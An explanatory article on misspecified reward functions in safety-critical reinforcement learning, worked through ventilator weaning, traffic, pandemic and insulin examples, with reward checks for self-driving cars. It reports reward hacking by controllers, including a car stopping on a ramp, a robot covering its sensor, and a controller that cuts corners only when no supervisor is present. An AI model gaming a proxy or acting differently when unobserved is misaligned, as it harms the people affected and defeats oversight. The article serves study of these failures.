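# Misspecified reward functions in safety-critical control and how to check them for unsafe behaviour

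## What a reward function tells a controller to do

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a controller by scoring its behaviour. The designer writes a reward function, a formula that gives a number to each thing that happens, instead of specifying what the controller should do in each situation. A learning algorithm then searches for the behaviour that collects the largest total. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function defines what to do and the algorithm works out how. Researchers have used these methods on driving, energy management and medical treatment, where a mistake in the formula can injure someone.

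One example is the decision to remove a patient's breathing tube. Intensive-care patients whose lungs are failing breathe through a tube connected to a mechanical ventilator, usually under sedation. Freeing a patient from the machine is called weaning, and taking the tube out is called extubation. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) reports that around 40% of intensive-care patients are on invasive ventilation at any given hour. Prolonged ventilation is associated with pneumonia, delirium, drug dependence and higher mortality. Premature extubation can force staff to put the tube back within two or three days, which causes severe discomfort and lengthens the stay. Physicians have tests for readiness, ending in trials of spontaneous breathing, but no agreed protocol, a gap that the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*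 (2019) also reports.

In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020) based a reward for deciding when to take a patient off a ventilator on three harms: more than 48 hours on the ventilator, reintubation after a failed weaning, and abnormal vital signs while the patient is off the machine. A controller that minimises time on the ventilator will take tubes out early and cause more of the other two harms, so the designer has to specify how much of one harm to accept in order to reduce another.

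### State, action, policy, return

The *state* is the information the controller acts on at a given step. In the 2020 ventilator work, it is a list of 32 numbers, including age, ventilator settings, vital signs, sedative doses and time already spent on the machine. The *action* is what the controller does next, which in that work is to choose each hour whether the ventilator is on or off. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the controller uses to choose an action in each state.

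After each step the reward function returns a number $r_t$. The *return* of a run is the sum of these numbers, with later ones usually discounted by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Patients differ and treatment has uncertain effects, so the same policy can produce many different runs. The *value* of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its average return over these runs, and the best policy has the highest value. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting of the field.

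Control engineers usually minimise a cost. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note that the cost in control theory and motion planning is the reward multiplied by −1, so minimising the cost maximises the reward. A flaw in a reward function is therefore also a flaw in the matching cost function. Knox and colleagues also point out that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

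### The reward as a weighted sum

Most of the mathematics of reward checking starts by splitting the reward into two parts:

$$R = w \cdot \phi$$

Here φ (phi) is a list of *features*, the measured quantities that the designer cares about, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. A feature can be any function of the state, including a sharply non-linear one, so the weighted sum does not limit which reward functions can be expressed, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. However, the sum cannot reflect anything that φ leaves out.

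Weights are constant, so they come outside the average, and the value of a policy becomes

$$J(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \text{the average of } \phi_0 + \gamma\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \dots \text{ under } \pi.$$

The vector μ (mu) holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. The definition goes back to Abbeel and Ng in 2004, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives it in this form. The vector w sets how much each feature is worth.

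A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Keep two of the ventilator harms and three steps, with γ = 0.9. The first feature is 1 in every step on the ventilator and the second is 1 in a step when staff have to reintubate. A policy called *Wait* keeps the tube in at steps 0 and 1 and removes it at step 2, by which time every patient copes. Its feature expectations are

- μ₁ = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9
- μ₂ = 0

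*Early* removes the tube at step 1. Four patients in five cope, and for the fifth the staff put the tube back at step 2, which adds one step on the ventilator and one reintubation, both discounted by 0.9² = 0.81:

- μ₁ = 1 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 1.162
- μ₂ = 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162

Suppose the designer penalises each step on the ventilator by 1 and each reintubation by 4, so that w = (−1, −4). *Wait* then has a value of −1.9 and *Early* has a value of −1.162 − 4 × 0.162 = −1.81, so a learning algorithm that works properly will choose *Early*.

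Doubling both weights would not change the choice or the ranking, because only their ratio matters. That is why Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. Two policies with the same μ have the same value under every w, even if they differ in ways that φ does not record. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a version of this with tolerances, in which a policy whose μ is within a small distance ε of an expert's has nearly the expert's value, even if nobody has recovered the expert's true weights.

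### Proxy reward, true reward and the test of misspecification

The formula that the designer actually wrote down is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the function that would express what the designer and the people affected want. Usually nobody can observe it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, state the test for a wrong formula in one line. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the proxy, and π* with a subscript for the best policy under each. The proxy is misspecified if

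$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_r)$$

A policy that is optimal for the proxy reward earns less true reward than the best possible policy.

Suppose that, on reflection, clinicians and patients would charge 5 for a reintubation and not 4.

| Policy | μ₁ | μ₂ | Value at w = (−1, −4), the proxy | Value at w = (−1, −5), the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.900 | 0 | −1.900 | **−1.900** |
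| Early | 1.162 | 0.162 | **−1.810** | −1.972 |

The choice has reversed. The tipping point is where the penalty for a reintubation is 0.738 / 0.162, or about 4.56, times the penalty for a step on the ventilator. When the weights are scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, the proxy is (−0.20, −0.80) and the true reward is about (−0.17, −0.83). Few designers would defend that difference as meaningful, but it determines whether a fifth of patients or none are intubated a second time. The tipping point also depends on the discount factor, and drops to exactly 4 when γ = 1.

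A reversed choice can lose little value. Near the tipping point the two policies have almost the same true value, and in the table the wrong choice lowers it by only 0.072. If the true penalty for a reintubation were 20, *Early* would be worth about −4.40 and *Wait* −1.90, so the same wrong choice would lower the true value by 2.5. Real ventilator rewards have more terms. The 2017 version by Prasad and colleagues had seven constants to set, and they concluded that their method showed "considerable sensitivity to the relative weighting" of the terms.

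The formal test applies only to the best policies, but trained controllers often fall short of those, so *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter criterion. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank any pair of policies in opposite order. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. The two rewards then rank no pair of policies in opposite order. If the true reward for the kitchen is 3 instead of 2, they do, because the proxy puts attic plus bedroom above the kitchen alone (2 against 1), while the true reward puts them below it (2.5 against 3). Cleaning all three rooms is still best under both rewards, so this proxy passes the formal test but fails the stricter one. The stricter criterion is very hard to meet.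 The paper proves that if a controller may choose among all policies, including those that randomise their actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies.

Both criteria have a weakness for safety work, because a controller can fall short of the best policy without harming anyone. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets the threshold of harm at the value attained without deploying the controller. Suppose the ward currently leaves the tube in for all three steps, which is worth −2.71 at the true weights. *Early*, at −1.972, is then an improvement on current care even though it comes from a misspecified reward. With a penalty of 20 for reintubation, it falls well below the baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also compares against a base policy. It defines reward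 hacking as optimising a proxy that tracked the true reward under the base policy and ending with less true reward than the base policy earned. For a hospital, the comparison with present practice probably decides whether anybody should use the controller, while the comparison with the best policy is the one that reveals an error in the formula.

### Unsafe behaviour with a correct reward

A controller may extubate a patient too early even when its reward function is correct. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a wrong objective as one that leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. If more data or a better learner would have prevented the early extubation, the reward function is not at fault.

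Unsafe behaviour may come from the learning process. The algorithm may have stopped at a poor policy, or found one that works only under training conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines failures that can occur in unfamiliar conditions even when the reward is perfectly specified.

The fault may also lie in the model of the world. Some methods first learn to predict what each action leads to, then use those predictions to plan. A planner with the correct weights (−1, −5) can still choose badly if its model puts the failure rate of early extubation at 10% when it is actually 20%. The planner then calculates a value of −1.486 for *Early*, better than the −1.9 for *Wait*, and picks *Early*. Patients suffer the same harm as they did under the wrong weights. According to *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018), even seemingly minor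 flaws in a model or planner can lead to catastrophic failure.

These causes need different remedies. More data and training help against poor learning and often against a poor model, but they can make matters worse when the reward is wrong. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with deliberately misspecified rewards and varied the learner's network size, action resolution, observation noise and training time. The more capable controllers often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the weaker ones, and in some cases true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. Logging real outcomes separately from the training reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises, is a practical way to tell the causes apart. If the return and the number of reintubations both keep rising, the reward formula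 is the first thing to check.

### Learning from fixed records

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the controller learns by trial and error: it acts, observes the result and adjusts. Hospitals cannot let a controller learn this way on patients. Levine and colleagues call treating patients with a partially trained policy "out of the question", and say that clinicians would find even a fully trained one a difficult prospect. Medical work therefore usually relies on *batch* or *offline* learning, in which the algorithm must find the best policy it can from a fixed set of past treatment records alone. The policy that produced the records, here the habits of past clinicians, is called the *behaviour policy*.

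An algorithm that learns only from records cannot explore, so if they contain no example of a good treatment, it may have no way to discover one. Any policy meant to improve on the clinicians must also sometimes act differently from them, but the records show only the results of the clinicians' own decisions. Each departure can lead to patient states that the records hardly cover, where the policy's next decision is less reliable. Levine and colleagues give the worst case for a policy that has learned from correct answers and errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones. Over H decisions, its expected number of mistakes can grow as H²ε, compared with Hε if it could collect new states by acting. For three days of hourly decisions and ε = 0.001, those terms are about 5.2 and 0.07.

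Batch learning also takes away the designer's usual way of finding a bad reward, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe as a loop of writing a formula, training, watching what the controller does and editing the formula. With only records, the designer can't watch the controller act, but can still compute μ for the clinicians' own practice by averaging over the recorded patients. For a new policy, the designer has to estimate μ by reweighting those same records, a form of off-policy evaluation. Prasad and colleagues made this limit part of reward design in 2020 by admitting only rewards whose best policy performs much like recorded practice and can be evaluated with confidence from the records. In the three-step example, the case for or against *Early* depends entirely on a failure rate of one in five. If no clinician in the records ever extubated such patients at step 1, the designer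 can't estimate that rate from the records, whatever weights are chosen.

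## How first-attempt rewards lead to unsafe behaviour

Pan and colleagues (2022) named three errors a designer can make when writing a reward as a weighted sum of features, w · φ. In a *misweighting* error, the proxy and the true reward share the same features but weigh them differently. In an *ontological* error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as the speed of traffic in place of travel time. In a *scope* error, the proxy measures the right features over only part of the area or period that matters. Pan and colleagues also class leaving a harm out of the formula as an ontological error, although the repair is different because it requires a new feature. Their scheme does not cover another error, in which ending the run early scores better than carrying on.

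Most of the damage comes from giving behaviour more reward than it deserves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy reward function overly optimistic if it never gives a step less reward than the true reward would, and they find that most of the examples in a 2020 catalogue of reward hacking involve such proxies. Training steers a controller towards whatever the proxy rewards too much. Behaviour that it rewards too little only becomes rarer, which can still deprive a patient of a good treatment but seldom produces something bizarre.

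### Wrong weights

Setting the penalty for a reintubation at 4 when patients would set it at 5 is a misweighting. Pan and colleagues give the example of a traffic reward that combines travel time with acceleration, which it uses as a measure of carbon emissions. If the weight on acceleration is too low, the controller shortens trips even when this produces more emissions than the city wants.

Early training can hide an error in the reward function. In one test, an agent learned to play the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river. The true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, but the proxy reward used in training put too little weight on smoothness. At first, longer training raised both rewards. Later, the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell, so a designer who checked only early on would have found nothing wrong.

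Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that medical studies should make sensitivity to the reward weights a primary analysis. In Zhao's view, if small changes in the weights produce qualitatively different policies, the study's specification is faulty and there are no grounds for declaring one policy the best.

### A stand-in for the wanted quantity

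In the best-known case from Pan and colleagues, a simulated car stops on a highway on-ramp instead of merging. Most cars in the simulator follow a standard model of human driving, and the trained policy sets the acceleration of the others. For each car it controls, the policy observes only that car and the ones directly ahead and behind. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy reward is the mean velocity of all cars. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Policies with larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there.

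An example with invented figures shows how a car can raise the proxy reward, mean velocity, by stopping instead of merging. Suppose 20 cars drive at 25 metres per second on a clear highway, or at 22 if they have to let another car in. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 22. If it stops, the mean is 20 × 25 / 21, or about 23.8. Over a kilometre, merging gives every driver a trip of about 45 seconds. Stopping gives 20 drivers a trip of 40 seconds, but the average trip becomes longer than with merging once the stopped car has waited about 155 seconds. The stopped car's travel time grows without limit, while its effect on mean velocity is limited because its speed can't fall below zero.

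Sensor readings and progress markers are also stand-ins for what the designer wants. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small grid environments in which the controller receives one reward while a second, hidden score measures what the designer wanted. In one environment, a robot earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make every plant look watered by putting a bucket over its head. In another, a boat earns 3 points for each arrow it crosses in the right direction on a circular track, and it can collect as many points by moving back and forth over one arrow as by racing. Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, which became good at collecting the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score. The algorithms had no way of doing better, because the visible reward doesn't distinguish between behaviour that only looks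 successful, such as using the bucket, and behaviour that achieves the goal, such as watering every plant at once.

Medicine uses many stand-ins of this kind because the outcomes that matter take a long time to appear. Zhao gives the example of adherence, which is whether patients follow their prescribed treatment. A controller that sends reminders and is rewarded for adherence gets the same reward whether or not the drug helps the patient. Zhao also cites widely used risk scores that treated the cost of care as a stand-in for health, which introduced racial disparities into their results.

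### Measurement over too narrow a domain

A city that monitors velocity only on its highways can push congestion onto local streets. Pan and colleagues tested a version of this in the merging simulator. Their proxy reward measured velocity only near the merge, and the true reward fell.

A reward function can also penalise unsafe behaviour only some of the time. In another environment by Leike and colleagues, a supervisor is present in half of all runs, and the controller can observe whether the supervisor is there. The reward deducts 30 points for taking a short cut to the goal only when the supervisor is present, while the hidden score deducts them every time. The best policy for the reward as written therefore takes the long way round under supervision and the short cut otherwise. A hospital would create the same incentive if it recorded a complication only on day shifts and gave the controller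 the time of day as part of the state.

### A harm with no term in the formula

Pan and colleagues' pandemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules, which has five stages. The true reward includes health, the economy and political cost, and one of the proxies omits political cost. Larger networks trained on that proxy imposed restrictions sooner than smaller ones, before intensive-care units showed signs of an outbreak. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. But the rules were strict when the public could see little reason for them, which Pan and colleagues expect to cause unrest.

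*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists the weights for its version of this task: 10 for infections, 0.1 for a lower stage of restrictions and 0.01 for smooth changes, with political cost at 10 in the true reward and absent from the proxy. Because the features have different units, equal weights don't make infections and political cost equally important, but the omitted term is clearly substantial.

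Physical side effects follow the same pattern. In a grid environment by Leike and colleagues, a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. On the shortest route, it pushes a box into a position from which nobody can move it back. A longer route leaves the box retrievable, but the robot loses a point for each extra step and gains none for sparing the box. The hidden score subtracts 5 for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for one stuck in a corner.

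### An incentive to end the episode

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin and have to dose themselves. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages health over time, and too much drives it low, which can lead to coma or death. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained controllers for an insulin pump on 30 simulated patients. Every five minutes the controller reads a glucose sensor and chooses a dose. The reward is minus a risk score that depends on the glucose level b, in milligrams per decilitre:

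$$\text{risk}(b) = 10\,\big[\,3.5506\,\big((\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\big)\big]^2$$

The score is zero at about 139 and reaches 25 at both 70 and 280, so it rises much faster on the low side. (The formula printed in the paper has a misplaced bracket and gives the first constant as 3.35506. The version here reproduces the value of 25 that Fox and colleagues state for both levels.)

This reward is never positive, so each further step can only lower the return. The simulation stops when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000, and the formula therefore favours taking the patient to one of those limits as fast as possible to end the run. Fox and colleagues recognised this and added a penalty of 100,000 for reaching either limit.

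Suppose a half-trained controller keeps a patient at an average risk of 50 per step, and an overdose would end the run within an hour, or 12 steps, at an average risk of 200 per step. These figures are invented, but the discount factor of 0.99 is the one Fox and colleagues used.

| Reward per step | Carry on indefinitely | Overdose and end the run |
|---|---|---|
| Minus risk | −5,000 | **−2,270** |
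| Minus risk, with 100,000 off for reaching a limit | **−5,000** | −90,900 |
| 100 minus risk | **+5,000** | −1,140 |

Under the plain reward, the overdose gives a higher return than continuing. This incentive weakens as the controller improves. At an average risk of 8, continuing has a return of −800, and the overdose is no longer the better option. The last row shows another fix, which adds the same constant to every reward. This would not change which policy is best if all runs had equal length, but here runs can end early, and the constant makes the reward for each further step positive as long as glucose stays between about 36 and 573.

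Fox and colleagues found the penalty crucial when training controllers from scratch. On six patients, it reduced the share of ten-day test runs that ended in catastrophic failure, defined as glucose below 5, from 4.2% to 0.2%. They dropped the penalty when fine-tuning a controller already trained on another patient, because that controller was stable from the start. They also added 100 to every reward at that stage, which still protected these controllers against the original incentive.

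The 4.2% is weaker evidence for the incentive than it may look. A controller that fully exploited the plain reward would have failed on nearly every run. Some of the failures probably came from ordinary instability in learning, which a huge penalty for low glucose would also reduce. Changes that did not alter the reward had effects of similar size. On seven difficult patients, varying the random meals and sensor noise during training cut the failure rate from 2.05% to 0.15%. Choosing which saved version of the controller to use mattered even more. Almost half of the test runs failed with the final version, compared with 0.07% when Fox and colleagues first discarded any version that had let glucose drop below 30 in validation.

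Rare failures are also easy to miss. The fine-tuned controllers failed in 20 of 9,000 test runs, but the first five sets of random conditions, which covered more than 12 years of simulated treatment, contained no failures.

Zhao argues that a hard clinical exclusion should not exist only as a large negative reward, because an optimiser can accept the penalty in exchange for reward elsewhere. Discounting makes this easier. With a discount factor of 0.99 applied every five minutes, a penalty of 100,000 incurred a day later counts as about 5,500 now, and one incurred two days later counts as about 300.

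A reward based on length of stay, another of Zhao's examples, can favour premature discharge in the same way. Suppose a hospital's reward is −1 for each day in a bed. Discharge on day 3 scores −3 and discharge on day 5 scores −5. If 30% of the patients who leave on day 3 come back for another eight days, early discharge uses 5.4 days on average, but a run that stops at discharge leaves out the readmission days. Counting them in the same run would correct the ranking here, but the reward would still not penalise a death at home, which adds no days in hospital. Zhao presents the adherence and length-of-stay rewards as warnings, not experimental results.

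### Nine proxies and growing networks

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards in four simulators, including Fox and colleagues' glucose simulator. For each proxy, they trained policies using networks whose parameter counts spanned two to four orders of magnitude, then scored the policies on the true reward.

| Simulator | Error in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
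| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
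| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell under five proxies, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. The merging car, for example, stopped merging. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions and conclude that extrapolating visible trends cannot reliably detect them. A hospital that tested a small controller and then deployed a larger one trained on the same reward could encounter behaviour that never appeared in its tests.

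Only one of the four misweightings did harm, compared with three of the four ontological errors. This difference may not hold for the two types in general, since Pan and colleagues chose how severe to make each error. The table's entry for smooth movement in Riverraid also seems inconsistent with the fall in true reward under longer training, probably because the table records only the effect of network size.

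The other Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game score. The proxy turned out to be harmless because larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, which raised the score as well. Its designers had not planned this. However, some policies found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues.

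The evidence is weaker for measures of capability other than network size, because Pan and colleagues tested each in only one simulator. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly level. In the pandemic task, more frequent testing for infection gave the policy better information, but it lowered the true reward slightly and had no clear effect on the proxy reward. Only the third measure, longer training in Riverraid, both raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward.

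### Why a good correlation did not help

These failures can occur even when the proxy reward is positively correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs of each policy, once very early in training and once at the point of highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive. It was lower after training but still high, and reward hacking occurred anyway. The exception was their most famous example, the merging task with velocity in place of commute time, where the correlation was negative.

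A later paper, *Correlated Proxies*, partly explains this. It found that under ordinary human-like driving in the traffic simulator, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so those data contain almost no cases where average speed is high but commutes are long. Rewarding speed alone then trains the controller to produce such cases. A correlation describes only the situations that arise under the policy used to measure it, so a designer who computes it from current practice learns little about what a new policy will do.

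The same work retested three of the simulators. In its glucose task, the true reward is patient health and the proxy favours saving money on insulin, whereas Pan and colleagues used them the other way round. The table gives the true reward of the resulting policies, with traffic and glucose values in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (health is the true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
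| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Same, with a penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Same, with a penalty for unusual states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Policies trained on the proxy reward did worse than the base policy in all three comparisons, which confirms the central claim of the 2022 paper. The comparisons vary the training objective, not the network size, so they don't test the claim about sudden shifts.

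### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

Since the true reward is often unavailable, Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector could flag a bad policy without it. They gave each detector a *trusted policy*, one that people had verified as acceptable. For the velocity proxy, this was a network with a single hidden layer of four units. The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares the two policies' action probabilities in the current state, using one of two standard measures of distance between probability distributions, Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger. Its score is either the mean or the range of these distances.

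The table reports AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Task | Bad / acceptable policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 / 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, narrow scope | 9 / 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
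| Merging, velocity for commute | 7 / 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 / 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost left out | 6 / 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task, and none is best on all of them. A designer who does not yet know what kind of error the reward contains therefore has no basis for choosing among them. The samples are also tiny. Seven bad policies and three acceptable ones give 21 pairs to rank, so a single pair changes the result by almost five percentage points. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which presumably made the task easier than in practice.

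Comparing a controller's actions with those of a base policy may be the wrong approach for slow-acting treatments. *Correlated Proxies* describes a glucose controller that was trained to save on insulin, although the true reward is the patient's health. Its doses at each step are close to the base policy's but usually slightly smaller. These differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A detector that compares only actions could easily miss the problem.

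The results for training penalties in the earlier table support this. Penalising unusual actions left the glucose policy no better than the base policy. Penalising unusual combinations of state and action closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward, but only about 11% in the pandemic task. The table also shows each method at the penalty strength that performed best on the true reward. A designer with only the proxy could not choose the strength this way.

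### Whose objective counts as true

In the glucose task of Pan and colleagues, the proxy is health risk and the true reward is the patient's expected cost for hospital visits and insulin. (Their summary table gives the objective as minimising health risk, but their discussion treats cost as the true reward.) Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low glucose more than smaller ones by using more insulin. At $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, Pan and colleagues found that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall.

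At those prices, avoiding one emergency visit pays for about 4,200 units of insulin, which would last the simulated patients 70 to 264 days at their needs of 16 to 60 units a day. A treatment that uses five extra units a day has to prevent one visit every 2.3 years to break even. By this standard, the larger networks hacked their reward by making patients safer with extra insulin that cost more than the visits it prevented.

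Pan and colleagues defend judging treatment by cost because patients with little money may choose the cheapest treatment over the safest, and the proxy does ignore cost. But their cost total counts a severe episode of low glucose as a $1,350 bill and assigns no cost to the coma or death that may follow. Many clinicians would call the larger networks' treatment a success. Later benchmarks in *Correlated Proxies* and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also treat health as the true reward and use cost as the proxy, so the cheap treatment counts as the failure.

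The formal test of misspecification cannot settle this, because it takes the true reward as given. Either treatment can count as the hack, depending on which of the two formulas is taken as true. A patient who cares about both health and money would accept neither, because each leaves out a harm. Fox and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that their risk-based reward did not penalise insulin use and could lead to excessive use, and they suggested adding a penalty. The designer then has to decide how much extra risk of low glucose a patient should accept to save a unit of insulin, and the price of 32 cents a unit gives only the money saved.

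## Checking the formula before any training

A designer can find some of these errors on paper. The return of a run depends only on the run and the formula, so anyone who can describe a crash can calculate its return without running a learning algorithm or putting anyone at risk. In 2021, Knox and colleagues set out eight checks for reward functions and applied them to published work on self-driving cars. Four of the checks reveal definite faults, and the rest only possible ones.

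### Four checks that show a fault

| Check | What to compute | What counts as failure | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | For each term, whether it measures a wanted outcome or rewards a way of getting there | A term rewards a way of behaving, and nobody has shown that the best policy stays the same | Remove the term or use a safe form of shaping; define the true reward separately and report both returns |
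| Order of preference | The returns of two runs, where people agree which run is better | The worse run has the higher return | Adjust the reward until its order matches |
| Risk tolerance | The chance of success at which a gamble is worth as much as a safe default | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse | Adjust the reward until it breaks even at a risk people accept |
| Learnable loophole | The return of a run that shows a bad habit, and of the same run with only the habit taken out | The run with the habit has the higher return | Stop rewarding the habit |

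The loophole check examines behaviour, so it usually requires a trained policy. In a typical loophole, a car drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. The other checks in the table require only the formula.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, including every one they could find on this subject at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They reconstructed the reward functions from ten of these papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. They were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping, such as a bonus for overtaking or a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane. One reward penalised every lane change, which also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten reconstructed rewards contained shaping, and none of those eight papers separated it from the true reward or argued that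 it left the best policy unchanged.

### A crash against a parked car

To check the order of preference, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a run in which the car never leaves its parking space. Nobody would choose the crash. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

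Under the reward for CIRL, a 2018 driving system, a car that crashes halfway through a trip can score higher than one that stays parked. Ten times a second, the reward adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour, and it subtracts 100 for hitting another vehicle. At 60 km/h, the car makes up that penalty in 0.17 seconds. Driving half of a one-kilometre trip at that speed adds 18,000, while the collision and a second spent in the wrong lane subtract 1,100. The crash therefore has a return of 16,900, compared with 0 for the parked car. Discounting doesn't help, because at CIRL's discount factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds away has practically no weight when the car sets off.

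Another reward failed for the opposite reason, because it penalized the car for standing still. It subtracted the difference between actual and desired speed, so the parked car scored −3,711 and the crash scored +175.

A reward that fails this check won't necessarily make a car crash. CIRL's reward gives 36,000 for a completed trip, so on an open road the best policy still arrives safely. The fault matters when the car can't complete the trip. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car blocked by an obstacle. If the reward deducts points for lack of progress, a long enough wait loses more points than driving into the obstacle.

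That review is the closest to a later audit. It sorts the terms of published driving rewards into categories such as safety, progress and comfort. Twelve of the works it covers use a fixed collision penalty, so a low-speed scrape is penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and nine leave out comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues call for a framework for validating rewards. The counts by Knox and colleagues cover papers published up to 2020, and newer rewards may do better or worse.

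### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a crash below a parked car and still accept far too many crashes. To measure this, let p be the chance of completing the trip at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{trip}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{trip}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

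Knox and colleagues call p the *indifference point*. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash. The crash comes halfway through another trip, so the distance driven per crash is the trip length times (p/(1 − p) + 0.5).

Suppose a successful 10 km trip is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash halfway −50. The ratio is 50/100 = 0.5, so p is 1/3, and the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km. Under this reward, any car that crashes less than once every 10 km should be on the road. A designer can also run the calculation backwards, from an acceptable crash rate to the return a crash must have:

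| Distance per crash at the indifference point | Return of a crash |
|---|---|
| 10 km | −50 |
| 1,000 km | −9,950 |
| 100,000 km | −999,950 |
| 1,000,000 km | −9,999,950 |

These returns cover the whole run, including progress before the collision. If half a trip earns 50 for progress, the collision term must be 50 lower than the return, which makes it −10 million in the last row.

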